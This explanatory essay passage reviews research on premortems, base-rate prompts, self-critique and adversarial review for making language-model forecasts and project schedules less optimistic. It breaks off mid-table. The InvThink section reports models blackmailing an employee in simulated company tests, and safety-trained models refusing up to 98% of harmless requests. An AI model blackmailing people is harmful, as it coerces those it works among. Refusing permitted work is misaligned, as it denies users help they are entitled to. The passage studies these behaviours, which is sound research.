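The best evidence for premortems is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which *The premortem* describes. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo and recommend changes. Experts rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. Compared with teams that brainstormed, the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also better at finding serious problems that planners had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based.

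A team can find many risks in a premortem and still leave an overambitious plan mostly unchanged. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams early in year-long projects. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games.

### What could carry over to a language model

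Klein's main explanation is that people hesitate to criticise a plan in front of colleagues, and a premortem gives them permission to do so. This doesn't obviously apply to a model, which has no colleagues. If its training rewarded pleasing answers, asking it to explain a failure might still draw out criticism it would otherwise omit, but that is a guess.

Premortems also bring together what different people know. The laptop problem emerged because one person knew about the equipment and others knew about a faster algorithm. A model can draw only on its training, the prompt and whatever it can look up. Running the premortem five times may produce more ideas, but it won't reveal that the clinic's only technician is about to go on leave. The manager should put the same question to the receptionists and the supplier.

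The changed premise is more likely to carry over to language models, because a model's answer depends on the situation in the prompt. A model told "The clinic missed its deadline" is led to explain the failure, while a model asked "Is this schedule realistic?" may offer reassurance. Schoenegger and colleagues included a premortem among their forecasting prompts, but a forecast about a world event doesn't involve a plan that the model could repair.

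The causes that a model lists may have little to do with what drives its estimates. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) used eleven prompts, including a premortem, to ask models which uncertain facts would matter most in forecasting 15 events. They compared the answers with the facts on which about 30 separate forecasts of each event had disagreed. The two lists matched less often than they would have if shuffled at random.

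For example, a model predicted that Frontier Airlines' cash would be important to forecasts of its possible bankruptcy. The forecasts also varied in how much weight they gave to a rival airline's recent bankruptcy. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the forecasts used web searches and the model that made the predictions had only the question. But the match was also poor for 59 basketball games, where the model was given the same reports as the forecasters. The study didn't test whether the listed facts affected the real outcome. Its main comparison pooled all the prompts, so it doesn't isolate the premortem.

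An easy extra check for the clinic's manager would therefore be to request the schedule in several fresh sessions and compare the reasoning behind the shortest and longest estimates. If they differ mainly on how long it takes to clean the records, she can time the cleaning of 200 records before setting a deadline.

### InvThink

*InvThink* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) describes a version of the premortem for language models that is meant to prevent harmful answers rather than optimistic schedules. The model first lists ways its response could cause harm, explains the consequences, and sets rules to prevent them. It then writes an answer that follows those rules.

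Kim and colleagues tested this as a prompt and as a training method. For training, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add harm lists, averaging 2.4 harms each, to about 30,000 example conversations. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these examples, training them to write both the list and the answer. In a further stage, which used reinforcement learning, the models wrote several answers to each request, and training favoured those that an automatic moderation tool rated less risky.

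One test used 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine. Three language models rated the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Qwen-3-8B scored 3.12 without any safety prompt or extra training.

| Method | Without harm lists | With InvThink |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.39 (general safety instruction) | 2.02 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.95 | 1.58 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.62 | 1.22 |

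Across the three models in this test, the InvThink prompt lowered the average score from 3.22 to 2.19. A general safety instruction lowered it to 2.62 with a similar number of tokens, so longer output probably does not explain all of the reduction with InvThink. In simulated companies where a model could blackmail an employee, the InvThink prompt also reduced the rate of blackmail by 90% on average.

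Listing harms was not always enough to make a model answer safely. In one example, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a question about chemical reactions in the kitchen and a list of its risks, but the model still described a mixture that produces toxic gas. When the prompt also contained an analysis of the consequences, the model suggested safe experiments instead. A model with 32 billion parameters was safest with two to five lines of reasoning about harm, and slightly less safe with more.

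It is also unclear whether thinking about failure caused the improvement. Kim and colleagues rewrote 23,063 training examples to list positive goals instead of harms, keeping the structure and total length the same. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-2.5-7B on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones. The two copies were equally safe, which suggests that the structured reasoning may matter more than its focus on failure. But both copies also refused 98% of the harmless requests in another test, and a safety test can hardly reveal a difference between two models that refuse almost everything.

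The refusals are also the main side effect. A different model that went through both stages of training refused 36% of harmless requests, or 32% when training penalised unnecessary refusals. Refusing everything resembles a uniform shift in estimates, because it prevents every harmful answer without showing that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Tests on plans

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to project planning. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had models write detailed plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. Some faults, such as slicing a lemon without first picking up the knife, stopped a plan immediately, while others, such as cutting vegetables on a board that had held raw chicken, stayed hidden.

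One prompt told the model to predict what each action would change, check for problems, and revise the action before moving on. This reduced GPT-5.4's faults from 2.86 to 0.81 per plan and Claude Opus 4.6's from 3.70 to 0.84. The share of GPT-5.4's plans without any faults rose from 13% to 54%. Llama 3.3 70B improved less, and all 100 of its plans still had at least one fault.

This prompt is related to a premortem but doesn't tell the model to assume that the whole plan has failed. Lu and colleagues also tested its two parts separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking each change reduced the immediate faults from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but had no effect on the hidden ones. Checking for hazards halved the hidden faults and had little effect on the immediate ones. For the clinic, a similar prompt would have the model state after each step where the current records are and who can use them, then what could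 go wrong. The model might then notice that bookings made during the export would be missing from the new system.

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an agent criticise and revise its plan before carrying it out. The agent used a list of common planning errors, such as choosing an unsuitable tool, drawn from earlier runs on other tasks. It could also make a new plan if it got stuck. On 165 research and tool-use tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 46.1% to 58.2%, while the cost rose by 17.6%.

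Without the list of past errors, the success rate was only 50.3%. The original agent solved seven fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review also found serious faults in 74% of the plans it checked, so a warning alone was little help in identifying unusually risky plans.

These results suggest that a premortem may work better with a record of past failures. The clinic's manager could ask the supplier why earlier migrations ran late and include the answers in the prompt. If the supplier also says how often each problem occurred and how many weeks it added, the manager can replace the model's guesses in the table of causes with those figures.

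## Which prompts helped when they were tested side by side?

Schoenegger and colleagues tried base-rate prompts, a premortem, a self-critique and a simulated debate on the same forecasting questions. Most of the 37 prompts they tested hardly changed accuracy. Prompts that asked for base rates did slightly better than the rest, but in the main analysis the gain could have been due to chance. Two prompts that asked for more elaborate reasoning clearly reduced accuracy. All the questions were about public events, not project plans.

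### One question, 38 wordings

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year, and another was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Each model answered each question once per prompt, without looking anything up. The researchers had registered their procedure and analysis in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the best results afterwards.

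The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other prompts each added an instruction or reworded the request. The table shows how ten of them changed the Brier score, where a negative change means better forecasts.

| Prompt | Key instruction | Main analysis | Simple difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | −0.019 |
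| Base rate first | Start from "the historical frequency of similar events" | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Premortem | Explain how the event happened, then how it failed to happen | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Echo | Repeat the question before answering | −0.006 | −0.011 |
| Multiple reference classes | Combine several classes, weighted by how informative they are | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Self-critique | Review the answer for "potential errors or omissions" | −0.004 | −0.009 |
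| Simulated debate | Simulate a debate before answering | −0.003 | −0.008 |
| Overconfidence warning | "Be cautious of overconfidence" | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it for each new fact | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Generate five answers, evaluate them and pick the best | +0.033 | +0.028 |

Only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant in the main analysis. The gains were also small in practical terms. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. An improvement of 0.011 equals the gain from forecasting 61.4% instead of 60% for an event that then happens.

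The overconfidence warning barely affected the answers and did not make the forecasts more cautious. The average forecast was 13.7 percentage points from 50% with the warning and 13.4 points from 50% without it.

Unlike Klein's exercise, the premortem asked the models to imagine both success and failure. It set both scenarios a year in the future, although the questions resolved within weeks. The average forecast rose from 45.3% to 46.9%. This result therefore doesn't show what would happen if the clinic's manager asked a model to imagine only that the migration had failed.

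Prompts for Bayesian reasoning produced the boldest forecasts, averaging 19.9 points away from 50%. A model using this method could go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose it starts at 40% and finds three news reports that each seem to double the odds. It ends at 84%, but if all three reports rely on the same source, the odds should double only once, which gives 57%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without reasoning properly about probabilities. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% but did not make them less accurate, so boldness alone was not the problem.

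### Why the two analyses disagree

The researchers also ran a simpler analysis, which did find small gains. They used a t-test to check whether each prompt's average difference from the control was larger than chance would explain. With 37 prompts and the usual 5% threshold, about two would pass by luck if none had any effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Three prompts still passed: the two base-rate prompts at the top of the table, and one that asked for the general principle behind the question.

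The t-test treats about 390 forecasts per prompt as independent, but they come from four models answering the same 100 questions, and a surprising result can make all four models wrong together. If the differences for any two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the uncertainty in the average would be about 1.4 times as large as the t-test's estimate, and neither base-rate prompt would show a statistically significant effect after the correction.

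The researchers chose a mixed-effects model in advance as their primary test. It accounts for differences in how hard the questions are and how well the models forecast. Both reasons make it the safer analysis to rely on, but its published figures need careful interpretation.

Schoenegger and colleagues describe these figures as differences from the control. They look more like differences from the average of the 37 prompts, because they add up to almost exactly zero and nearly all are about 0.005 higher than the simple differences. The researchers also seem to have corrected for multiple tests twice. The test statistic for frequency-based reasoning corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, but the paper gives 0.128 before correction and 0.774 after it. A single correction would turn 0.01 into 0.128, so the prompt's effect would still not be significant at the 0.05 level.

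If this reading is right, the base-rate prompts did not clearly beat a typical alternative prompt in the main analysis, though they may still have beaten the bare request for a number. But the echo prompt, which only made the model repeat the question, produced about two-thirds of the simple gain from "base rate first". Much of the benefit could therefore come from the model writing something before it answers.

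Some of it could also be a uniform shift, since "base rate first" lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%. Lowering every forecast by d changes the Brier score by:

d² − 2d × (average forecast − share of events that happened)

If a third of the events happened, lowering every forecast by 2.5 points would improve the score by about 0.005. The same reduction would account for the full simple gain of 0.016 only if about 12% of the events happened.

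### Combining the prompts

In a second experiment, the researchers combined the more promising prompts and added others from earlier papers and automatic prompt generators. They tested 18 new prompts on the original four models and on o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering.

None of the combinations reliably helped. The best one asked for a base rate, a list of pros and cons, accounts of success and failure, other scenarios, and a frequency out of 100 similar cases. It improved the Brier score by 0.009 in the main analysis, which was not significant. The reported differences from the control were 0.000 for "base rate first" with step-by-step reasoning and +0.004 for the premortem with other scenarios, but as in the first experiment, these figures appear to be differences from the average prompt. In the simpler analysis, several combinations beat the control before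 correction for multiple tests, but none did afterwards.

The only significant effect was again harmful. It came from a ForecastBench prompt that asks the model for the odds of an event, two or three related statements, and new odds if each statement were true. The prompt worsened the score by 0.023, even though experienced forecasters had written it.

Both experiments used the same 100 questions. The researchers chose prompts for the combinations partly because those prompts had done well on these questions, which should have given the combinations an advantage. That makes the lack of a clear gain more convincing, but it also means the second experiment is not an independent replication.

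### From public events to project plans

An accuracy test on public events can miss a prompt's effect on optimism. Some questions ask about bad outcomes, such as a bankruptcy, where "yes" is not the hopeful answer, so there may be no consistent optimism for a prompt to remove. Project plans could be different. If a model gave each of its plans a 90% chance of success and only half succeeded, lowering every estimate to 70% would improve the Brier score by 0.12. That is about eleven times the gain from "base rate first" in the main analysis, although lowering every estimate equally would not help identify which plans are more likely to succeed.

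The study also can't show what happens when the base-rate prompt includes records. For some questions, a base rate adds little. For example, one December day is about as likely to be warmer than another as colder, so a model that answers 50% has already accounted for the base rate.

### Newer models

These results come from 2024 models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared newer models to people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Either way, a prompt that did little for GPT-4o may have a different effect on a current model.

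*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the closest later test. Without search tools, six models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, predicted the results of economic studies from the researchers' preregistered plans. Each model predicted the size of an effect, such as how many percentage points a pricing change would add to the share of visitors who buy something. Predicting a size is closer to estimating a cost or duration than answering a yes-or-no question is.

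Vivalt compared the standard prompt with two alternatives. One asked the models to consider relevant literature using a structured reference class, and the other asked for a mixture of scenarios. Neither systematically improved accuracy across the models. The standard prompt already asked for an average and a range, so it was a stronger baseline than the control in the earlier study. It also left less error to correct, since for five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

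The study also included a crude outside view, which predicted each paper's results from the average of the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, on a common scale based on how much each outcome normally varies. Astra evidently made use of study details that the broad average left out. A narrower reference class, made up of older trials of the same intervention and outcome, also gave an error of about 0.035 after an adjustment for the size of the effects. This second comparison is less certain because the older trials were a different sample and the difference from Astra was not statistically significant.

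Vivalt's repeat runs show that small gains can be due to random variation. When the models answered the identical prompt again, GPT-5.1's error rose by about 10% and Fable 5's fell by about 8%. In the earlier study, the gain from "base rate first" was only about 5% of the models' average score, and each model answered each question once. The researchers used a setting that reduces random variation, but repeated runs would have shown how much remained.

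Base rates also added little when a model could search for evidence. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a web-searching agent and tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions. For questions based on public data series, supplying the base rate for each type of question had a negligible effect on the agent, which found better data by searching. The base rates did help a simple forecasting method that used no language model. On prediction-market questions, supplying the market's current probability helped substantially.

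Murphy also had the agent keep a running summary of its estimate, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. On an accuracy index from 0 to 100, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2 points, but didn't clearly help GPT-5.4. A prompt that works with one assistant may not work with another.

Explicit Bayesian updating again did worse than the ordinary method in Murphy's tests. It may work better when the model can calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs, but that reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improved their results. The paper tested probabilistic reasoning, not forecasts of real events.

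The weak result for simulated debate also fits later work. In the first experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, a similar prompt, in which "Alex" argued for yes and "Morgan" for no, worsened the score by 0.009. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used separate models that shared their forecasts and then revised them. Groups of different models may have improved, but groups of three copies of one model did not. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a mathematical result that helps explain this. Under certain assumptions, debate does not raise expected accuracy when all participants have the same information. If the manager wants two assistants to debate the schedule, she could give one the supplier's records and the other the staff rota.

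### Searching for a better prompt

*Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (christian and Wilson, 2025) used software to search for new prompt wordings that might work better. The optimised prompts significantly improved forecasts from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and moderately improved those from GPT-4.1, but did not help DeepSeek-R1. A prompt optimised for one model tended to work better on other models from the same company than on models from elsewhere, though this finding is tentative. In Kacholia's *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, nine models reviewed their forecasting results and refined their own prompts, but their forecasts did not improve.

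Developers still include the outside view in longer instructions. Ye and colleagues tell their agents to establish the outside view before considering the specifics, so that a vivid story does not dominate the estimate. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) attributes its strong results to other methods: searching for good evidence, averaging independent runs, having a supervising agent reconcile disagreements, and correcting the probabilities statistically. Murphy also found that averaging several runs helped, but an approach based on the supervising agent did worse than a simple average.

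The clinic's manager could ask for the schedule in five fresh sessions and average the estimates, which would reduce random variation but not an error that all five share.

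## Can a model correct its own schedule by criticising it?

A model that rereads its own schedule can catch mistakes visible in the text, such as a wrong total, but rereading can't supply missing facts, such as how long a particular supplier takes to deliver. In the forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues, a self-critique prompt made almost no difference, but the questions involved no plan to check. Most of the other evidence comes from maths problems, puzzles and small simulated planning tasks, where a program can check the answers.

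### Four mistakes in one schedule

Suppose the clinic also wants check-in kiosks for its waiting room, and the assistant writes a five-week schedule. According to the request, Dana, the technician, works 35 hours a week, and Lee runs the reception desk.

| Task | Week | Person | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the kiosks and wait for delivery | 1–4 | Supplier | – |
| Clean the patient records | 1–2 | Dana | 60 |
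| Load the records into the new system | 3 | Dana | 30 |
| Write the training guide | 3 | Dana | 25 |
| Train the receptionists on the kiosks | 4 | Lee | 20 |
| Install the kiosks | 5 | Dana | 15 |
| Total | | | 130 |

Three of the mistakes are visible. The hours add up to 150, not 130. Dana has 55 hours of work in week 3. Lee trains the receptionists on the kiosks a week before Dana installs them, because the assistant overlooked that the training depends on the installation. A good self-critique would correct the total and move the training guide to week 4 and the training to week 6.

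The schedule is now consistent, but it allows four weeks for the kiosk delivery, and the supplier usually takes twelve. Dana can't install the kiosks until week 13, and the training moves to week 14. The original schedule was nine weeks too short, and the self-critique added only one week.

The model might still flag four weeks as possibly too short, since its training text probably includes accounts of late deliveries. This warning would reflect a recalled base rate for deliveries in general. It would be useful if it prompted the manager to phone the supplier, but she couldn't learn from it that this supplier needs twelve weeks.

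### Early experiments

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, partly because many of the wrong options looked relevant.

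Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but they used the answer key, which someone planning a project doesn't have, to stop the process once the model was right. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the maths problems.

The wording of the review also mattered. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2 to report any serious problems, its maths accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% in one round, but it fell only to 58% when they asked the model to verify the answer and explain.

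*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks closer to planning, with 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

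GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it in a separate request and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared this with versions in which a program reliably checked the solutions. In one version, GPT-4 received only a verdict of right or wrong on each attempt. In another, it received no feedback and answered the original question again until the program accepted an answer or it had made 15 attempts.

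| Task | Single answer | Self-critique | Program replies right or wrong | Fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-critique helped in Blocksworld and hurt in the other three tasks. GPT-4 often rejected good solutions, including 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

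The colouring result is relevant to Dana's double booking. If each point is a task, each colour a worker, and a line joins any two tasks that overlap, a valid colouring is a rota in which nobody does two jobs at once. GPT-4 was therefore poor at confirming that a valid rota was valid, even though it had all the information it needed.

On three of the tasks Stechly and colleagues tested, detailed feedback added little beyond reliably telling the model whether its answer was right. They conclude that this was true overall, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the checking program named the first error, compared with 60% when it replied only right or wrong. It therefore seems worth telling a model which task in its schedule breaks which rule.

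### When self-correction works

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, when developers had trained the model to do it using a large set of examples, or when the answer could be split into parts that were easy to check. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

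The model can check some parts of a schedule one at a time, such as each worker's hours and each pair of dependent tasks. It can't check a delivery time this way, because confirming it takes the same knowledge as estimating it.

The survey also found that many positive results came from unfair comparisons, because some researchers used answer keys and others started with a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues show the second problem in a task where the model had to include a list of required words. In the original study, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues improved the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The clinic's manager should therefore put Dana's weekly limit in the original request instead of saving it for the review.

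*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite view and cites many papers as evidence that models can correct themselves. But Kamoi and colleagues criticise at least three of those papers for using answer keys or weak first prompts.

### Why another round can make things worse

A critic can fix mistakes more often than it creates them and still lower accuracy. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round of critique, f the chance that the model fixes a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. After the round, the share of right answers is:

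p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the critic fixes 20% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 10% of right ones (s). If 80% of first drafts are right, one round lowers the share to 76% and a second to about 73%, because right first drafts outnumber wrong ones four to one. If only 40% are right, one round with the same critic raises the share to 48%. This may partly explain why GPT-4 lost accuracy on maths problems that it nearly always solved but gained in Blocksworld, where it started at 40%.

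Time estimates can drift in a similar way. If the manager asks for the weakest assumptions in a six-week schedule, the model will probably find some and may add a week. If she asks again, it may find others and add another week. If every round adds a week, the schedule is eight weeks long after two rounds and ten after four, so the estimate depends on how often she asks. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes a related effect, in which models became less accurate when a user challenged their answers.

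To test whether the model would add the same time to any schedule, the manager can run the same critique on a finished project's schedule that proved accurate, with the outcome removed. If the model adds as many weeks to that schedule as to the new one, it is probably adding time whether or not the schedule is optimistic.

### Reasoning models

Newer models may be better at finding errors visible in the plan itself. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, so a first draft may already include some self-checking. This training works best where a program can grade the answer quickly. It can reward a model for noticing a wrong sum, but a project's real delivery time may not be known for months. Reasoning models may therefore improve more at checking a plan's consistency than at estimating how long tasks will take. This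 is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result.

Early tests of reasoning models in 2024 showed large gains in planning, but the models were still unreliable on bigger problems and on problems with disguised names. OpenAI's o1-preview recognised only 27% of the Blocksworld problems that had no solution. In Lu and colleagues' simulated kitchen, GPT-5.4 made far fewer mistakes when it predicted and checked each action while writing a plan. GPT-4's early failures therefore probably understate how well current models can check a plan's internal logic, but the kitchen experiment didn't test a review of a finished schedule.

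### Expensive ways to plan

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) compared nine ways of getting a model to plan. It used 50 small tasks, such as moving packages between cities, placing patients in hospital beds and assigning work to computer servers. Ten of the tasks had no solution. A program checked every action. The study tested four older models without special reasoning training: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

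Some methods produced a complete plan at once. Self-Refine drafted a plan and criticised it for up to three rounds, while Tree of Thoughts scored several possible continuations and kept the best. In the other methods, an agent acted one step at a time, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. The success rates below are averages across the four models on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Method | Tokens per task | Success |
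|---|---|---|
| Single request for a plan | 1,500 | 35% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 4,300 | 48% |
| Self-Refine | 7,100 | 34% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 28% |
| Basic agent | 25,600 | 23% |
| Agent with a critic | 45,100 | 19% |

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the most expensive strategies raised costs by up to 20 to 30 times without improving average success. That range roughly matches the token counts, since Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a single request and the agent with a critic used 30 times as many. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first cost much less and may have helped. Its gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only 40 tasks, any one model had to gain about 25 points to reach significance.

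Self-Refine had little chance to help, because the researchers limited its critique to unknown names, wrongly specified actions and formatting. Only 1.3% of the plans were malformed, while around half contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a model can find a missing dependency in its own plan.

The agent with a critic is a better test. The critic was the same model as the agent, saw the same history, and approved or rejected each action before it happened. Impossible actions still ended 66% of attempts, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic's rejections also used up the agent's limited steps, and 15% of attempts ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

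The models also rarely identified impossible tasks. Across all the methods, they did so in 32 of 360 attempts, although their instructions explained how to report such tasks, and the agent with a critic never did. A manager who asks for a six-week schedule for work that takes twelve weeks could easily get one, even after a review.

### What rereading can't add

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, explain mathematically why a critic that shares the planner's records has limited value. Let M be everything available when someone makes the final decision, and let V(M) be the lowest average loss that any decision rule using M could achieve. The loss could be the Brier score, for example. If a test or an outside check adds new information W, then:

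V(M, W) ≤ V(M)

The new information can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because a perfect decision-maker could ignore it. Rereading M leaves that limit where it was.

Suppose 40% of plans like the clinic's finish on time and nothing in the plan shows which ones will. The best forecast is 40% for every plan, which gives an average Brier score of 0.24. Now suppose a call to the supplier divides the plans into two equal groups, and 70% of one group and 10% of the other finish on time. Forecasts of 70% and 10% improve the average score to 0.15. Rereading the plans could not achieve that score without the call.

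This limit applies to a model that uses its information perfectly, and real models often fall short of that. If a first draft contains a wrong total, the model has not made full use of what it wrote, so rereading can still improve the draft. The theorem only rules out improvement beyond what the records support.

In March 2026, Ao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on quiz questions. It answered 90.7% correctly when it worked alone, but accuracy fell to 43.5% when three agents passed the work along without any new information. A critic should therefore see the whole schedule rather than another agent's summary of it. On questions about invented facts, which the model couldn't have learned in training, the model scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one.

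In a later experiment that was closer to scheduling, a planner matched tasks to providers using brief reports about who might be available, and got five of eight assignments right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right. A reviewer who could open the full records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per assignment. The researchers calculated that the planner and the first reviewer had already made the best possible choices from the reports, so further thought could not have helped. Eight cases are very few, but this calculation makes the result more convincing.

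### Giving the critic something to check against

Different kinds of outside information expose different mistakes in the kiosk schedule.

| Added information | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Constraint checker | Dana has 55 hours of work in week 3 |
| Staff calendar | Dana is on leave in week 5 |
| Test result | The new system rejects 60 of 500 trial records |
| Supplier's past deliveries | Kiosks usually take twelve weeks |

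A constraint checker is a program that tests a schedule against written rules. For a small clinic, a spreadsheet is enough. The assistant lists each task with its hours, worker, start week and the tasks that must come first. Formulas add up the hours, compare each worker's load with the weekly limit and flag any task that starts too early. The assistant corrects the flagged lines, and the spreadsheet checks them again.

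The checker can catch only the errors its rules cover. In the block-stacking experiments, the program had every rule of the simulated world. The clinic's spreadsheet would accept a four-week delivery because it has no rule that delivery takes longer. It would also accept training scheduled before installation if nobody had entered that dependency. A model's critique could help by suggesting missing dependencies for the manager to confirm.

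None of the self-critique experiments compared a criticised schedule with how long a real project took, so they can't show how much self-critique reduces a schedule's optimism. They do support using programs to check sums and rules.

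## Does an adversarial reviewer give better estimates?

Telling a reviewer to look for faults makes its estimates less optimistic, but may not help it tell good work from bad. The main evidence comes from Kaddour and colleagues, who compared ordinary and adversarial reviews of finished code. Most other research on adversarial reviewers covers code, exam-style questions or debates, not project plans.

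### Three estimates for each task

Kaddour and colleagues picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where models make changes to real software projects and hidden tests grade the results. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

Before the work, an agent could read the task and the project's files but could not run or change anything. After the work, a standard reviewer judged the proposed change, and an adversarial reviewer looked for faults before judging it. In the table, overconfidence is the average estimate minus the true success rate.

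| Model (true success rate) | Estimate | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before work | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | Standard review | 39 points | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | Adversarial review | 26 points | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before work | 77 points | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Standard review | 55 points | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
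| | Adversarial review | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before work | 37 points | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| | Standard review | 34 points | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | Adversarial review | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The adversarial instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three models. Standard reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the failed tasks, and adversarial reviewers did so for 45%.

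The adversarial estimates were still poor. Every Brier score in the table is worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Answering with the model's true success rate every time would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

In one task, a book search had to return an extra identifier. The proposed change added it to a list of default fields, and the standard reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer read further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave 25%; the change failed. In another task, the adversarial reviewer dismissed its own concerns as minor and gave 85% to a change that also failed.

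The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the standard reviews did, for all three models. The differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may reassure a reviewer. For example, an agent gave itself a 45% chance of success on a browser task because it couldn't look up the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the solution failed.

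*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of exam questions, fits this explanation. It asked models how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, in a prompt that did not also ask for the answers. On expert-level chemistry, this reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 0.49 to 0.16. On some easy questions, it made calibration worse because the models became underconfident.

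Before the assistant writes a schedule, the clinic's manager could likewise ask it to estimate the chance that the migration will finish within six weeks. That estimate may still be far too high, since the estimates Gemini gave before starting work averaged 99%.

### Did the reviewers find anything?

The next table shows how far the adversarial instruction lowered the estimates on successful and failed tasks.

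| Model | Drop on successful tasks | Drop on failed tasks | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
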